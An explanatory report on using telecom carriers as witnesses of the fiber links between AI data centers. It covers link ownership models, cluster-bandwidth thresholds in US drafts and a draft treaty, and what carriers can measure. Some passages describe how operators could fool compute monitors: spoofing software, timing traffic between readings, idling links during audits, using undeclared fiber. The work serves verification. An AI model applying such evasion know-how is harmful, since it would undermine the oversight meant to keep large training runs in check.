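# Telecom carriers as witnesses of the optical links between AI data centers

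## How AI data centers are linked over long distances, and who owns each part

Companies that train large AI models have begun to spread the work over several data centers joined by optical fiber. The processors in a training run constantly exchange results, so the capacity of the link between two sites limits how well they can work as a single machine. Telecom carriers (companies that own or operate fiber or optical equipment and sell its use to others) supply many of these links, so they could serve as witnesses. A regulator, auditor or foreign government checking a data-center operator's account of its sites could ask the carrier how much capacity joins two of them and where each link ends. What the carrier could tell them depends first on which parts of the link it owns.

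Companies spread their processors across sites partly because few places can supply enough electricity for all of them. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) reports that the company's planned processor clusters had outgrown its existing campuses, even counting the neighboring land, and that its planners searched outward for sites close enough to keep the delay between processors small.

*Optical Network Digital Twin* (Nishizawa, Miotto and colleagues, 2026) reports that large-scale training across several data centers is not yet in wide commercial use, though advanced demonstrations have begun. But the largest firms are building for it. Microsoft has its own wide-area network for AI, and Meta writes that the connection between one pair of its AI sites is twice the size of the global backbone it had built over the previous ten years.

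### The path of one signal

Engineers call a connection between switches in two data centers a long-haul link when it runs roughly 100 km or more and has amplifiers along the way.

At Meta, the signal starts in a layer of large switches called backend aggregation, which gathers traffic from the processor networks in several buildings and sends it to other regions. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives examples of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions (a petabit is a million gigabits), over switch ports of 800 gigabits per second each. The switches on long routes have deep memory buffers to hold data already in transit when the receiving switch signals a halt. Meta also encrypts the traffic between these switches with MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet links, so anyone who handles the light further along the route is handling encrypted data.

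The port works with electrical signals. Over short distances, a plug-in module turns these into light. Meta uses one type of module up to about 3 km and another up to about 10 km. Beyond that, a transponder turns the data into an optical signal suited to long distances, and another turns it back at the far end. Meta's older transponders were separate boxes between the router and the fiber, each drawing up to 2 kilowatts to carry 4.8 to 6.4 terabits per second. In its newer design, a plug-in module inside the router does the same job and draws an extra 10 to 15 watts. Meta says the new design cuts power use by 80 to 90% overall. Separate boxes made it clear where the data equipment stopped and the optical equipment began. The optical channel now ends inside the router, and Meta's engineers describe the split as less clear than before.

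Nearly all such transponders use coherent optics. Before 2010, most systems sent data by varying the brightness of a laser, at 10 gigabits per second on each wavelength, and the receiver measured only brightness. Nishizawa and colleagues explain in their survey that engineers could not simply push this method to 100 gigabits per second because pulses spread out as they travel through glass, the two polarizations of the light drift apart, and amplifiers add noise. A coherent transmitter encodes data in the phase and polarization of the light as well as its strength. The receiver recovers all three by mixing the incoming light with its own laser, and a signal processor then undoes much of the distortion by calculation.

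In the format that first brought 100-gigabit wavelengths into wide use, the phase of the light takes one of four values, encoding two bits, and using both polarizations doubles this to four bits per symbol. At 25 billion symbols per second, that makes 100 gigabits per second, though real systems send somewhat faster to leave room for error correction. Sending symbols faster or putting more bits in each one raises the rate, but more bits per symbol requires a cleaner signal. The same fiber can therefore carry very different amounts of data, depending on the devices at its two ends.

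Next, a multiplexer combines the channels from many transponders, each with a laser of a slightly different color, onto one fiber. This is called dense wavelength-division multiplexing, or DWDM. The return traffic runs on a second strand, and the two strands make a fiber pair. Meta puts 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second on each pair, or 51.2 terabits per second in total. If all the traffic between two of Meta's regions travelled this way, 16 petabits per second would take about 313 fiber pairs, and 48 petabits per second would take about 938. Without multiplexing, each channel would need its own pair, and the same traffic would take 20,000 to 60,000 pairs.

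Glass absorbs light, so in-line amplifiers strengthen the signal at intervals. Juniper Networks' *Optical Inline Amplifier Description* covers a typical one, which uses a length of fiber treated with the element erbium to amplify all the channels of the DWDM signal in both directions. It amplifies the light directly, without converting it to an electrical signal, so it doesn't decode any of the channels.

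The amplifiers sit in unstaffed huts, often in remote places, with racks, cooling, batteries and a diesel generator. According to Meta's *ILA Evo* (2025), early American routes had a hut every 30 to 40 km, but better fiber and electronics soon increased the spacing to 80 to 100 km, where it has largely stayed. A 500 km route therefore needs four to six huts. If one hut fails, the whole intercity route fails, and the route cannot grow if one hut has no room to expand. A speaker in the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7* (2026) describes huts of 17 to 200 racks on cables that often hold 864 strands, and adds that space and power in the hut limit how many of those strands an operator can amplify. Meta has avoided these limits so far because its first AI links are shorter than about 150 km and need no huts in between.

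On some routes the light also passes through optical switches, usually reconfigurable optical add-drop multiplexers (ROADMs). According to *Leveraging Digital Twin Technologies* (Nishizawa, Anazawa et al., 2026), a ROADM separates the incoming light by wavelength, lets the operator drop any channel or add a new one, and recombines the rest. Operators can change the setting remotely, so a channel that ends in one city this week could end in another next week.

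AI links often need less flexibility than this. Cignal AI (2026), a research firm that follows the optical equipment market, reports Ciena's view that simple fixed filters are enough where the traffic runs between two points and the customer fills the fiber on the first day. Ciena makes optical equipment, and Cignal AI compiled its summary with AI assistance from a webinar with Ciena and three carriers, so the summary mostly reflects sellers' views. A simpler kind of switch moves the signal to a spare path when the first one breaks. Meta uses these switches and needs separate monitoring tools to learn whether a circuit still has its spare path.

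At the far end, a demultiplexer separates the colors, and a second transponder recovers the data and passes it to the receiving switch. Everything between the two transponders (amplifiers, filters, multiplexers) makes up the line system. The carrier's responsibility ends and the customer's begins at a demarcation point, whose position on the route depends on what the customer has bought.

### Five ways to obtain a link

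A data-center operator can own the fiber outright. It then runs the line system and transponders itself, or hires someone to do so, and can change them without anyone's permission. The drawback is that a new route takes years to build.

More often the operator leases strands from a carrier that already has cable in the ground. These strands are called dark fiber because they carry no light until the customer connects its own equipment. Lumen tells customers on its *Dark Fiber* product page that "you install and manage the optical gear". Leases run from a few years to decades. The long form is the indefeasible right of use, a contract that neither side can easily undo. It commonly lasts 20 to 30 years, and the buyer pays a share of the maintenance. In one such contract, reproduced by FindLaw, the carrier Qwest grants another carrier, GTE, an exclusive right to use 24 dark fibers. The customer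 also needs somewhere to put its amplifiers. Lumen offers space and power for them along the route, so on a long link the customer's equipment can sit in the carrier's huts.

With a spectrum service, the carrier runs the line system and sells a slice of its light spectrum, and the customer attaches its own transponders. Lightwave's *Windstream Wholesale offers Managed Spectrum service* (2022) reported that Windstream sells a block of spectrum measured in gigahertz, and that the customer buys, installs and monitors the equipment at the ends. Uniti Wholesale's *Managed Spectrum* calls the product "equivalent to a slice of dark fiber".

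Kaeval, Fehenberger and colleagues (2021), in *QoT Assessment of the Optical Spectrum as a Service*, give an example of a contract for such a service. It specifies a slot 400 GHz wide, limits on the power the customer may send in, and a figure for optical noise, but no data rate. Carriers often withhold the measurements that would let a customer estimate the rate, partly because details of their sites and equipment could help an attacker. So Kaeval and colleagues sent test signals through 17 links on live networks to find out what each slot could carry, using transponders adjustable from 100 to 600 gigabits per second.

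With a wavelength service, by contrast, the carrier sells a fixed data rate between two points and provides the transponders as well as everything between them. Lumen's *What Is Dark Fiber* likewise says that the provider of a lit service owns the fiber and the equipment at both ends. The customer usually receives an ordinary short-reach optical signal, which engineers call "gray" because it has no assigned color, and connects it to its own switch. The carrier Colt said in Cignal AI's webinar that this gray handover remains the norm and that few customers have asked for long-distance modules in their own routers instead.

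The last option is a managed optical fiber network (MOFN), in which a carrier builds and runs an entire optical network for one customer. The customer is nearly always a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, though smaller AI cloud firms have started to buy too. The practice is older than the name, and Arelion's *Managed Optical Fiber Network* dates that carrier's service to 2012. Neos Networks' *Managed optical fibre network (MOFN)* explains that the provider raises capacity by adding wavelengths or upgrading the equipment at the ends. Ciena's *Managed Optical Fiber Networks (MOFN)* describes a hybrid in which the carrier builds and runs a dedicated line system and the hyperscaler deploys its own transponders over it as needed.

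The table gives the usual arrangement for each. "Carrier" means the company that sells the service, which may itself rent fiber from another.

| How the operator obtains the link | Fiber | Amplifiers and rest of line system | Transponders | Who can raise the data rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own fiber | Data-center operator | Data-center operator | Data-center operator | Data-center operator, alone |
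| Leased dark fiber, including long-term rights of use | Carrier | Data-center operator, often in the carrier's huts | Data-center operator | Data-center operator, alone |
| Spectrum service | Carrier | Carrier | Data-center operator | Data-center operator within its slice; the carrier must agree to a wider one |
| Wavelength service | Carrier | Carrier | Carrier | Carrier, when the customer orders more |
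| Managed network, fully run by the carrier | Carrier | Carrier | Carrier | Carrier, when the customer orders more |
| Managed network, hybrid form | Carrier | Carrier | Data-center operator | Data-center operator, up to the limit of the line system |

The last column matters most for a witness. In four of the six rows, the customer can swap its transponders for faster ones and multiply the traffic on the link without telling the carrier. What the carrier might notice anyway depends on the service.

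Product names don't reliably indicate which row applies. Lumen sells its managed network as an add-on to dark fiber, and pairs the strands with network equipment of the customer's choice. Arelion groups dedicated shelves of transponders on a shared system with whole dedicated networks. In India, according to Cignal AI, the carrier builds and manages the network, while the hyperscaler often pays for the fiber and equipment and drives the choice of technology. In North America, Zayo offers terms that let a customer eventually take over the network. In any of these cases, only the contract would establish who owns the transponders on a given date.

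One link can also fall under several rows. Meta keeps its metropolitan fiber rings separate from the long-haul fiber that connects to them, and a spectrum service can carry an optical signal across several carriers' networks in different countries without converting it back to electrical form. A carrier in the middle of such a path may see neither end.

The mix also differs by region. Cignal AI reports that hyperscalers' first choice in North America is dark fiber with their own equipment. In Europe, most of their connectivity runs through carriers because the routes cross so many borders. In India, a company needs a license even to lay fiber, so hyperscalers have to use a carrier. Managed networks are also significant in North America. In one recent quarter, three of Ciena's five largest customers by capacity were traditional operators.

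### How much fiber the AI companies are buying

Demand for long-haul fiber is growing fast, though the published figures come from companies that sell the fiber or equipment for it. Zayo's *The AI Bandwidth Gap Is Here*, a preview of the carrier's 2026 report on its own sales, states that demand for long-haul dark fiber doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that hyperscalers and carriers made 95% of long-haul purchases. Demand rose 52.6% the year before, according to Converge Digest's *Zayo* (2025).

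These numbers cover one company's orders. They draw on nearly 6,000 customers, but ISE Magazine's *AI Infrastructure Expansion Drives Record Demand for Fiber Networks and Bandwidth Capacity* places the doubling among Zayo's largest ones, and a few very big contracts could account for most of it. The 95% also combines two kinds of buyer that a verifier would want to separate. A hyperscaler that buys dark fiber will light it itself, while a carrier may be buying strands to sell a wavelength service or a managed network to that same hyperscaler. Even so, Zayo is spending on the basis of these orders, with 8,000 route miles under construction in a program that Fierce Network's *Zayo’s long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI* ties to a single AI customer, unnamed at the time.

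Brodie Gage, Ciena's chief product and technology officer, told Tomás in *AI drives new demands on optical networks, Ciena says* that hyperscalers and newer AI cloud companies are deploying routes with up to hundreds of parallel fiber pairs to carry tens of petabits per second. He expects the newest transponders to get 30 to 50% more out of existing fiber, while traffic on certain routes grows by 10 to 100 times or more, so most of the added capacity has to come from more fiber or a different design. Ciena sells the line systems that such routes need, so it has a commercial interest in high estimates. But Meta's 16 to 48 petabits per second between regions, at 51.2 terabits per pair, would also require hundreds of pairs, which makes the order of magnitude believable for the very largest builders. Gage did not say how many routes have reached that size.

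He also said the most immediate pressure is on metropolitan networks rather than long-haul ones, which fits Meta's account of its first AI links. A customer that leases dark fiber for a link of that length can run it entirely from its own buildings, with no equipment in a carrier's hut.

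## What a witness would have to state, and why a verifier would ask

A verifier has reason to ask about the fiber between two data centers because some rules for overseeing AI apply only to large groups of chips, and bandwidth helps determine which chips belong to one group. If the connection is fast enough, the chips at both sites count together, so two sites that are each under a threshold can exceed it as a pair.

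### When two sites count as one cluster

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired or owned, with its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own criteria, this duty covered only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", "transitively connected by data center networking of ...", and together capable of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training (Federal Register, 2023). Machines are "transitively" connected if they are linked directly or through other machines. Because chips in different data centers never formed one cluster under this wording, a link between data centers could not affect whether a cluster had to be reported.

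The department proposed its own criteria in a September 2024 draft regulation (Federal Register, 2024), which kept the figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but left out the words about a single datacenter. The draft covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". That could include chips at different sites, though an operator's lawyers might argue that a leased line of several hundred kilometers is not "data center networking". The preamble has only "networking of over 300 Gbit/s", which would make that argument harder. Neither wording specifies whether the 300 Gbit/s applies to one port or to the total across all paths between two sites.

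Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. These companies would have notified the department every quarter and then answered its questions. The draft lists training activities, model security and safety tests as topics for those questions. It doesn't list how a cluster's sites connect, though the department could have added topics. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed and not enacted. The draft cites the revoked order as part of its legal authority, so it looks unlikely to be adopted in this form.

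*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much stricter definition. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and keeps all sizeable groups of AI chips in monitored facilities. Its "covered chip cluster" is any group with more computing power or memory than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together".

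The researchers picked 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. They also wanted the limit to be low enough to make it hard to spread forbidden training over many small groups of chips. They call their numbers best guesses and write that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

No government currently enforces any of these three definitions, but they still show what a verifier might need to know. One modern long-haul channel runs at 800 gigabits per second, well above the thresholds of 25, 100 and 300. A witness who could show that a single such channel connects two sites would settle the bandwidth question under the MIRI draft, and probably under the Commerce draft too.

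Linking two sites changes whether they meet a threshold only in some cases, though. The Commerce threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second is about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate that Scher and colleagues use, so two sites with 60,000 each would fall under it separately and exceed it together. The largest AI companies build sites that exceed it alone, and any real AI data center exceeds the draft treaty's threshold of 16. For those sites, the link matters because the treaty also limits the total computation in a training run, and an inspector who watched only one of two linked sites might count only that site's share.

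### How much capacity joint training needs

Training a very large model across sites can take thousands of channels, though one channel is enough to cross a legal threshold. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. With about 3.7 million processors in total, the sites train a model with 72 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) in 100 days.

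Every site has a copy of the model and processes a share of each batch of text. It uses its share to compute a gradient, which holds one proposed correction for every parameter. The sites must combine their gradients before they update the model and start the next batch, and this exchange fills the fiber.

Epoch AI's calculation assumes a 100-day training run on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Making batches larger than about 1.1 billion tokens helps little, so the run takes about 1.8 million batches, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI lets the exchange lengthen the run by at most 5%, which allows about 250 milliseconds per batch.

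The gradient of a model with 72 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, is about 1.15 petabits. Epoch AI assumes a ring, in which each site passes partial sums to its neighbors in both directions, so every link carries roughly one full gradient per batch. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fiber, which leaves about 226 milliseconds for sending the data. That requires slightly more than 5 petabits per second. Epoch AI specifies 6 petabits per second in each direction, so the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. At 51.2 terabits per second on each fiber pair, this requires about 120 pairs between neighboring sites.

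Nobody has built this network, but the capacity is plausible, since Meta's examples for traffic between two of its regions start at 16 petabits per second. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, which is the weaker part of the calculation. If the operator allowed one second for each exchange instead of a quarter of a second, the run would take up to 20% longer and the requirement would fall to about 1.2 petabits per second, or 23 pairs. Epoch AI also assumes that processors sit idle during the exchange, which it calls pessimistic, since a site can start sending the first finished parts of a gradient while it computes the rest. The batch size is an extrapolation from smaller training runs. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can find enough power for them.

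Its cost estimate is relevant to what a witness should report. The whole network costs about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, although this excludes the amplifiers along the route. Burying fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and the glass for each additional pair adds about $57 per kilometer. An operator or carrier that has already dug the trench therefore has little reason to limit the number of strands, so a route may well contain many more pairs than anyone uses.

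NVIDIA has reported a real training run between distant sites, at a far smaller scale. It trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two cloud data centers about 1,000 km apart, in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, with 1,536 processors in each. Together they ran at more than 96% of the speed of the same number of processors at one site. NVIDIA's software combined the gradients within each site first and sent only the combined result over the long link, in pieces, while the processors went on computing. The account promotes that software and gives no figure for the link's capacity.

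At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange would be roughly 5.4 terabits, which one 800-gigabit channel could carry in about seven seconds and a full fiber pair in a tenth of a second. NVIDIA also measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds. Light needs about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km of fiber and back, so either the cable took a much longer route or the equipment along it added delay.

Evidence from Meta covers far more processors over much shorter distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes the bandwidth between buildings by its oversubscription ratio. A ratio of 1:8 means the links out of a building can carry an eighth of what the processors inside could send. Meta's buildings within one region are tens of kilometers to 100 km apart, with ratios of roughly 1:3 to 1:8. Between regions, which are hundreds of kilometers apart, the ratio is 1:8 or worse.

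Meta has run training jobs on more than 100,000 processors across several buildings, with 11.3% of all traffic crossing between buildings. Ninety-nine percent of that crossing traffic arrived within 85 microseconds, in which time light travels only about 17 km through fiber, so the figure does not describe long-haul links. Still, it shows that a single training job can have nearly nine-tenths of its traffic inside buildings, so a verifier could not conclude that two sites worked separately just because they had far less bandwidth between them than inside them.

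Engineers can also change how much data crosses the link by dividing the work differently. In Meta's deployment, as in Epoch AI's case, each building processes its own share of the data and exchanges gradients with the others. Engineers can instead put some layers of the model in one building and the rest in another, and send intermediate results between them. Li and colleagues found that dividing the data works better for some model designs and dividing the layers works better for others. The same fiber can therefore be enough for one model but not for another.

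### Telling training from other traffic

A verifier can learn from capacity what two sites could do together, but would have to look at the traffic to learn what they are doing. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether the volume of traffic reveals training. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, supervised the work. The paper proposes capping the rate at which machines may exchange data. Training needs a constant exchange of gradients, while inference (running a finished model to answer users) needs only the users' requests and the model's replies, so a low cap should stop training and let inference through.

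The experiments used two machines with two processors each and a 100-gigabit connection between them. Training a model with 8 billion parameters sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines. Answering text requests used about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images reached 700 kilobytes per second in bursts. The proposed limit is 1 megabyte per second, at which the training runs could not finish in a reasonable time. All the inference stayed under this limit except the initial loading of the model onto the processors, which would need an exemption.

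Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own monitoring software "trivially spoofable". It runs on the machines of the operator under inspection, so the operator controls everything the verifier sees. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, and an operator could try to fit its traffic between readings, at least until a separate alarm on the hourly total went off. It also watched only the ports that the experiment used. Their scheme therefore requires the operator to attest that the monitor covers every link between machines and that nobody has altered the figures. An operator with something to hide would lie about both, so the verifier has a reason to want a second party who can see the link.

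The experiment gives little direct evidence about links between distant sites, because all its traffic passed between two machines in one cluster. Its margin also shrinks when whole sites are involved. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack-sized node of 72 processors needs about 1.4 megabytes per second to serve text from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The smallest site in Epoch AI's case would hold about 1,530 such racks, which together would need about 17 gigabits per second. To train the same model across two sites, each would send the other a 1.3-terabyte gradient per step, or about 1.1 terabits per second each way at the ten seconds per step that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume.

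Between two data centers, training takes roughly 60 times more traffic than inference, compared with a hundred thousand times more between two machines. The gap is smaller because inference traffic grows with every rack, while two sites exchange a single combined gradient however many racks they have. A factor of 60 is still large, but data centers also send each other stored data, backups and finished models, which could fill a terabit link for hours. Training methods that communicate rarely would narrow the gap further by reducing training traffic. A high traffic figure on a long-haul link is therefore weaker evidence of training than the same figure between two machines.

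Two 800-gigabit channels could carry the 1.1 terabits per second in the example. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit in their draft treaty. Two of the 64 channels that fit on a fiber pair might therefore be enough for a run that the treaty would ban, while Epoch AI's model would need 7,500 channels. The capacity two sites need to train together depends on the model, so a verifier would first have to decide which models it is worried about.

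### Five statements about one pair of sites

An honest witness could answer the question "Are these two sites connected?" in several ways. Suppose that an operator has data centers 300 km apart and leases two fiber pairs between them from a carrier. The operator has attached transponders to one pair and runs eight channels over it at 800 gigabits per second each. The other pair is dark. The table gives the accurate version of five statements a verifier might request.

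| Statement | Accurate answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A link exists | Two fiber pairs run between the sites, one lit and one dark | Whether the operator plans to light the dark pair |
| Where the link ends | At a fiber panel in each of two named buildings | What the operator has connected behind the panels |
| How much it can carry | 6.4 Tb/s now; up to 102.4 Tb/s if the operator filled both pairs with 64 such channels | How soon the operator could add the equipment |
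| How much it is carrying | Anything from nothing to 6.4 Tb/s, at a given time | What the traffic is for, and what it will be tomorrow |
| No other link exists | The carrier doesn't know | Links from other carriers, and fiber that the operator owns |

A carrier could be wrong here even about whether a link exists. If it searched its systems for active services, it might find nothing, because on leased dark fiber it provides only the fiber. A search of its lease contracts would turn up two fiber pairs but not show which one the operator uses. A verifier therefore has to ask about leased fiber whether or not it carries light.

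A carrier could truthfully state where its cable ends and still leave the verifier wrong about where the link ends. The lease must name two buildings, but the operator could run its own fiber from the panel at the end of the carrier's cable to a third building.

A witness could defensibly state either of two capacities for the link in the example, and they differ by a factor of 16. Lit capacity is what the equipment now on the link can carry, which is the figure to compare with a threshold in force today. Potential capacity is the most the link could carry with the best equipment, and it matters more to a verifier who wants early warning. The operator can also change lit capacity quickly. Li and colleagues cut the bandwidth between two clusters to a twelfth for their tests by taking 44 of 48 links out of use, which didn't require touching the fiber.

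Traffic changes even faster. The operator in the example could keep the lit pair nearly idle during an audit and fill it the next day. To rely on traffic, a verifier would need a continuous record, which would show only volumes if the operator encrypts the data, as Meta does. The draft treaty's condition that chips "are networked to perform workloads together" depends on use, so a statement about capacity alone would not show whether the condition is met.

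The last row of the table is the hardest to fill, and how much this matters depends on what the verifier wants to prove. One truthful statement about one sufficiently fast link is enough to show that two sites exceed a bandwidth threshold, but showing that they stay below it requires accounting for every link between them. The MIRI draft's 25 Gbit/s limit applies to the sum of these links. Three 10 Gbit/s connections from three different carriers would exceed it, though each carrier could truthfully report a link well under the limit. An operator that claims its sites are separate is in effect claiming that no other link exists, which no carrier can confirm from its own records.

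### Testimony, device evidence and measurement

How the verifier gets its information also matters. Someone at the carrier can sign a statement based on the company's contracts, maps and billing records. A device can also produce signed evidence. For instance, a transponder could report its data rate and sign the report with a key stored in its hardware. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, has published an architecture for this kind of evidence. Or the verifier can send an inspector with test equipment to measure the link at the buildings where the fiber ends.

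Sarbakysh and Moskvin make a similar distinction about the operator's own reports. In trust-based attestation, the operator only asserts that its figures are right, while in hardware-based attestation, a security chip backs them with cryptography. Because people use "attestation" for both, a verifier told that "the link is attested" needs to ask whether a company or a device signed, and what evidence supports the signature.

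In the example of the two pairs, each form of evidence has a different weakness. The carrier's testimony covers both pairs, but it is only as accurate as the carrier's records. The transponders on the lit pair could sign an accurate statement that they run eight channels at 800 gigabits. Their signatures would not prove which building they are in, and the dark pair has no transponders. An inspector could confirm on the spot that one pair carries light and the other doesn't, but only for that day and for the panels the inspector knew about.

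A carrier's records would help even a verifier with inspectors in the building, by giving them a list to compare with what they find. The MIRI draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and someone who can examine the chips can also look at the fiber panels. If the carrier reports two fiber pairs and the operator shows the inspectors one, they would know to look for the other. Under a lighter arrangement such as the Commerce draft, which would have relied on quarterly emails from the companies, a carrier might be the only outside check on the operator's account.

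### The case for carriers in six premises

The argument for using carriers as witnesses can be broken into six premises:

1. *Carriers can observe capacity.* A carrier that only leases out dark fiber may know how many strands the customer has without knowing what runs over them.
2. *Carriers can observe endpoints.* They need to know where their cables end in order to sell and repair them. The premise also requires that the end of the cable be the end of the link, or that the carrier can tell when it isn't.
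3. *A distant verifier can check what they report.* A foreign government has no reason to accept a carrier's letter at face value. It needs signed evidence from devices, measurements of its own, or some other way to catch a false statement.
4. *Carriers are independent and reliable.* The operator under inspection is also the carrier's customer, and sometimes a very large one. Carriers also have to keep accurate records and protect their equipment from tampering.
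5. *Carriers may lawfully speak, and will answer for errors.* A statement that breaches a contract or a secrecy law may never reach the verifier, and one that costs nothing to get wrong deserves little weight.
6. *The links carriers see are the ones that matter.* If operators run their most important links over fiber they own, or find ways to train without fast links, carriers could report everything they know and still miss the training.

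Some of these premises can fail without invalidating the whole case. If a carrier could count the strands on a leased route but knew nothing about the equipment, the verifier could still calculate the route's maximum capacity by assuming the best available equipment on every pair. It could also catch an operator that had declared fewer pairs than the carrier counted. If carriers were too dependent on their customers, the verifier would have to discount their testimony, but signed evidence from devices might still have some value if neither the carrier nor the operator could alter it.

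If the sixth premise fails, carriers could still expose an operator that hid a leased link, since one contract is enough to do so. But a verifier could no longer take carriers' silence as a sign that two sites were separate. If the fifth fails, the process can stop altogether, because even a well-informed and honest carrier cannot help a verifier if the law forbids it to answer.

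## How much a carrier can say about capacity

Using carriers as witnesses assumes that they can observe a link's capacity. Whether they can do so depends on the service they sell and on which of four figures the verifier wants.

The four measures are contracted capacity, lit capacity, potential capacity and traffic. Contracted capacity is what the customer has bought, stated in gigabits per second for a wavelength service, gigahertz for a spectrum service and strands for dark fiber. In the earlier example of two leased fiber pairs, the contract would list the pairs but no data rate, while the lit capacity was 6.4 terabits per second out of a potential 102.4.

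Gaps of this size are normal, so a verifier can't treat a half-empty link between two data centers as unusual. *Opportunistic QKD* (2026), which proposes sending encryption keys over idle fiber, describes a substantial part of installed fiber as unlit, kept in reserve so that operators don't have to dig again when demand grows. Even on lit fiber, average traffic stays well below capacity because operators leave room for bursts.

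Carriers already report some of these figures for undersea cables. The U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires companies that hold capacity on a cable between the United States and another country to report it annually. The FCC's *Filing Manual for Section 43.82 Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026) requires each company to add what it owns to what it leases from others, subtract what it leases out, and state the result in gigabits per second as of December 31. The company then divides the total into activated and non-activated capacity. Activated capacity includes unused capacity that the company could use immediately, so the figure corresponds to lit capacity rather than traffic. An officer of the company must certify the report.

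According to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Reminds Cable Landing Licensees and Common Carriers* (2026), the agency has since adopted rules, not yet in force in February 2026, under which it will also collect available, planned and design capacity. Companies will have to identify each fiber pair or block of spectrum they sell, lease or buy, and state whether they control the terminal equipment at the ends of the cable. In the order that adopted these rules, the FCC (2025) also set up a one-time survey of who owns or operates that equipment, which will gather information about "system capacity, spectrum, or the lighting of a fiber". The FCC estimates that the whole order will cost $2.5 million a year for 91 licensed cable systems. The rules and the survey don't cover the fiber between two inland data centers, but they suggest that carriers could report similar figures for those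 routes at modest cost.

### What the carrier sees under each service

On a wavelength service, the carrier knows both the contracted and the lit capacity because it took the order and installed the transponders. For example, Midco (2026), a carrier in the American Midwest, announced a five-year agreement with the data center company Switch to connect AI infrastructure in Ellendale, North Dakota, with Chicago. The order covers more than 500 circuits of 400 gigabits per second each on two separate routes, or 200 terabits per second in total, the same capacity Epoch AI gives for the transatlantic cable MAREA. If a verifier asked about this customer, Midco could produce the order, the invoices and a list of transponder ports, and the three should agree.

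The announcement describes the two routes as "full path redundancy". If each route backs up the other, the customer may plan to use only about half of the 200 terabits at any time, although all of it is lit.

The announcement also mentions that the network relies partly on "strategic partnerships", so other companies may own part of the route. Converge Digest's *Nokia ICE7 drives 100 Tbps optical corridor across the Midwest* reports that the carrier Aureon has built a 100-terabit route between a data center development in North Dakota and the Chicago area, with an upgrade path to 400 terabits. Both carriers use Nokia equipment, but neither announcement mentions the other, and the projects may be separate. If Aureon's route is one of Midco's two, though, a verifier who added up the carriers' figures would count 100 terabits twice. The FCC's rule of subtracting what a company leases to others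 applies to undersea cables, and a verifier of land routes would need a similar rule.

The same reasoning applies to a managed network that the carrier runs entirely. If the customer brings its own transponders instead, as with a spectrum service or a hybrid managed network, the carrier knows the width of the slot it sold and can measure the light that enters it, but doesn't know the data rate.

How much a carrier can measure depends on how it has set up its equipment. In *Real-Time Streaming Telemetry Based Detection and Mitigation of OOK and Power Interference*, Raj, Dass and colleagues (2025) explain that in some configurations the carrier sees only the total power across the customer's whole block of spectrum. Finer monitoring can be costly, or can damage the signal by passing it through too many filters. To try to get around this, on a 273 km test network with three customers, they divided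 each customer's block into slices 6.25 GHz wide only at the switch where the light enters the network, and read the power in each slice. A 300 GHz block then gives 48 readings, enough to show which parts of the block the customer is using and roughly where the channel boundaries are.

Carriers have a commercial reason to want such readings, since one customer's signal can disturb neighboring signals. In a survey of 25 network operators that Raj and colleagues cite, 60% were concerned about the power that customers send into these services. A verifier could benefit from the monitoring that carriers install for their own protection.

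A carrier can't determine a link's data rate from power readings alone. When Kaeval and colleagues tested live links, one signal carried 200 gigabits per second and another carried 300. Both ran at 69 billion symbols per second and occupied about the same width of spectrum, so a carrier that measured only power could not tell them apart. It could give a range of possible data rates, and the customer could change the rate within that range by changing a setting on its transponder.

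A carrier can count the strands it leases as dark fiber. A long route consists of many lengths of cable, whose strands technicians fuse end to end at splice points. Splice records list which strand joins which, so the carrier can confirm that a leased pair runs unbroken between its two ends. This establishes that the pair could carry tens of terabits per second, whether or not the customer has attached any equipment to it.

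If the route is long enough to need amplifier huts, the carrier may also be able to estimate roughly how many fiber pairs a customer has lit. Customers often rent space and power in the carrier's huts, so the carrier knows how many racks each customer occupies and, if it meters the electricity, how much power those racks draw. Every lit pair needs amplifiers in every hut, so a customer with half a rack in each hut has probably not lit a hundred pairs, and one that goes from two racks to ten is probably lighting more.

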